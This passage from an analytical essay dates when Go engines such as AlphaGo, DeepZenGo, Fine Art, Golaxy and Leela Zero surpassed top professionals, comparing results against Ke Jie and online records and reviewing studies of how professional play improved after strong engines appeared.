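Hassabis's description is imprecise, because 9-dans differ so much in strength. It fits DeepZenGo, which by then had won two of its six long games against title holders, but looks low for Fine Art if Tencent's online figures are right. Hassabis spoke on the day AlphaGo completed its 3–0 win over Ke Jie, a 9-dan, so he was in effect ranking both engines below AlphaGo. But he was describing competitors, and AlphaGo had not played either of them in public.

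### Comparing engines through Ke Jie

AlphaGo can then be compared with the tournament engines only indirectly, through people who played both. If Elo rating differences added up perfectly, AlphaGo's lead over Golaxy would equal its lead over Ke Jie minus Golaxy's lead over Ke Jie.

Ke lost every relevant game. AlphaGo beat him three times in Wuzhen, so it was at worst about 150 points weaker than he was. Golaxy beat him once, so it was at worst about 640 points weaker. Neither estimate has an upper limit, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show which engine was stronger or by how much. More games would narrow the range of possible differences only if Ke won some of them.

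Online records include more games than tournament records. In the winter of 2016–17, AlphaGo's Master version won all 60 of its fast games, and in October 2017 DeepZenGo won 134 of 144. If the two had the same win rate, the chance that all ten losses would be DeepZenGo's is about 3%. Master also seems to have faced stronger opponents on average, so it was very probably the better engine, even though DeepZenGo had ten more months of development. The same comparison doesn't show whether Master was better than Fine Art, which reportedly won 99 of 100 games on Fox later in 2017. If those two had the same win rate, the one loss would be Fine Art's 63% of the time.

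The fast pace of Ke's online games with Fine Art is another problem, because a win at that pace doesn't show that a program would win a long game like those in Wuzhen. DeepZenGo, for example, did far better in its fast games on Tygem than in its long games.

Professional play was also changing. In the first game in Wuzhen, Ke opened by playing at the 3–3 point in the corner, a move that was rare among professionals but that AlphaGo favoured, according to Google. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. It used Leela Zero to estimate how much each of a player's first 15 moves reduced the chance of winning, compared with the engine's own choice. The average loss was 2.47 percentage points a move before strong engines became public, and about 0.76 points (30%) smaller afterwards.

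Professionals' openings improved over time. The study's regression gives a gain of 0.22 points in the second quarter of 2017, when AlphaGo played Ke, and about 0.72 a year later, when Golaxy and ELF OpenGo were beating professionals. Players under 27 gained more than older ones, and Ke was 19 in Wuzhen. The later engines therefore probably faced stronger opponents, so an equal score against the same person would understate their strength relative to AlphaGo's. The size of this effect is unknown because the study covers only openings and the average professional.

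### Dates in published work

Few published studies try to date the spread of Go strength, and most of those do so for another purpose, such as measuring what humans learned. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tie the arrival of superhuman AI to 15 March 2016, the end of the Lee match, but use the phrase for a series of events through 2017. They used KataGo to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, and found that move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

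Choi and colleagues give the date as February 2017, when the free program Leela received an update based on deep learning. They call it the first public program to outperform the best human player. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, use October 2017, when Leela Zero was released. They compared 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals with an engine's choices, and concluded that the players improved after the open-source programs came out. Seeing AlphaGo's moves had apparently not been enough. An open engine also shows its winning chances and how it would answer each alternative, so a player can find out why a move is bad.

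| Work | What it dates | Its date | Date from the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | top human-level play by AlphaGo | 2017 | March 2016 |
| Shin and colleagues, games from 1950 | arrival of superhuman AI | March 2016 to 2017 | January 2017 |
| Choi and colleagues | first public superhuman program | February 2017 | May 2018 |
| Shin and colleagues, Korean games | open-source superhuman programs | October 2017 | May 2018 |
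| Tanksley and Wunsch | first successful replication | after October 2017 | November 2016 to March 2017 |

The last column uses the earliest date with reasonable public evidence. For public programs, that date is 2 May 2018, when ELF OpenGo was released. Both studies of professionals give earlier dates, one by 15 months and the other by about seven months.

The February 2017 date is hard to accept as a statement about playing strength. In August 2017 Leela only just reached the knockout stage at Ordos and lost its first match in that stage. DeepZenGo won the tournament but was still losing most of its long games to title holders. An engine well behind DeepZenGo in August can't have been far above the best professionals in February, unless it ran on very poor hardware at Ordos.

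October 2017 is too early a date because only Leela Zero's code existed then, and the program still had to learn the game. Tanksley and Wunsch report that Leela Zero's sister project for chess, which started in late 2017, took several months to get from weak play to beating a grandmaster. Leela Zero itself was strong by April 2018, when it came third at Fuzhou.

Neither fault necessarily spoils the studies' findings about human learning. A program can be useful to a professional before it can beat one, particularly in the opening, which Choi and colleagues measured and where observers had rated DeepZenGo highest. Shin Jin-seo said in 2019 that he had been studying with such a program since 2017, and Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero. These players had access to programs before there was public proof that any program they could download was superhuman.
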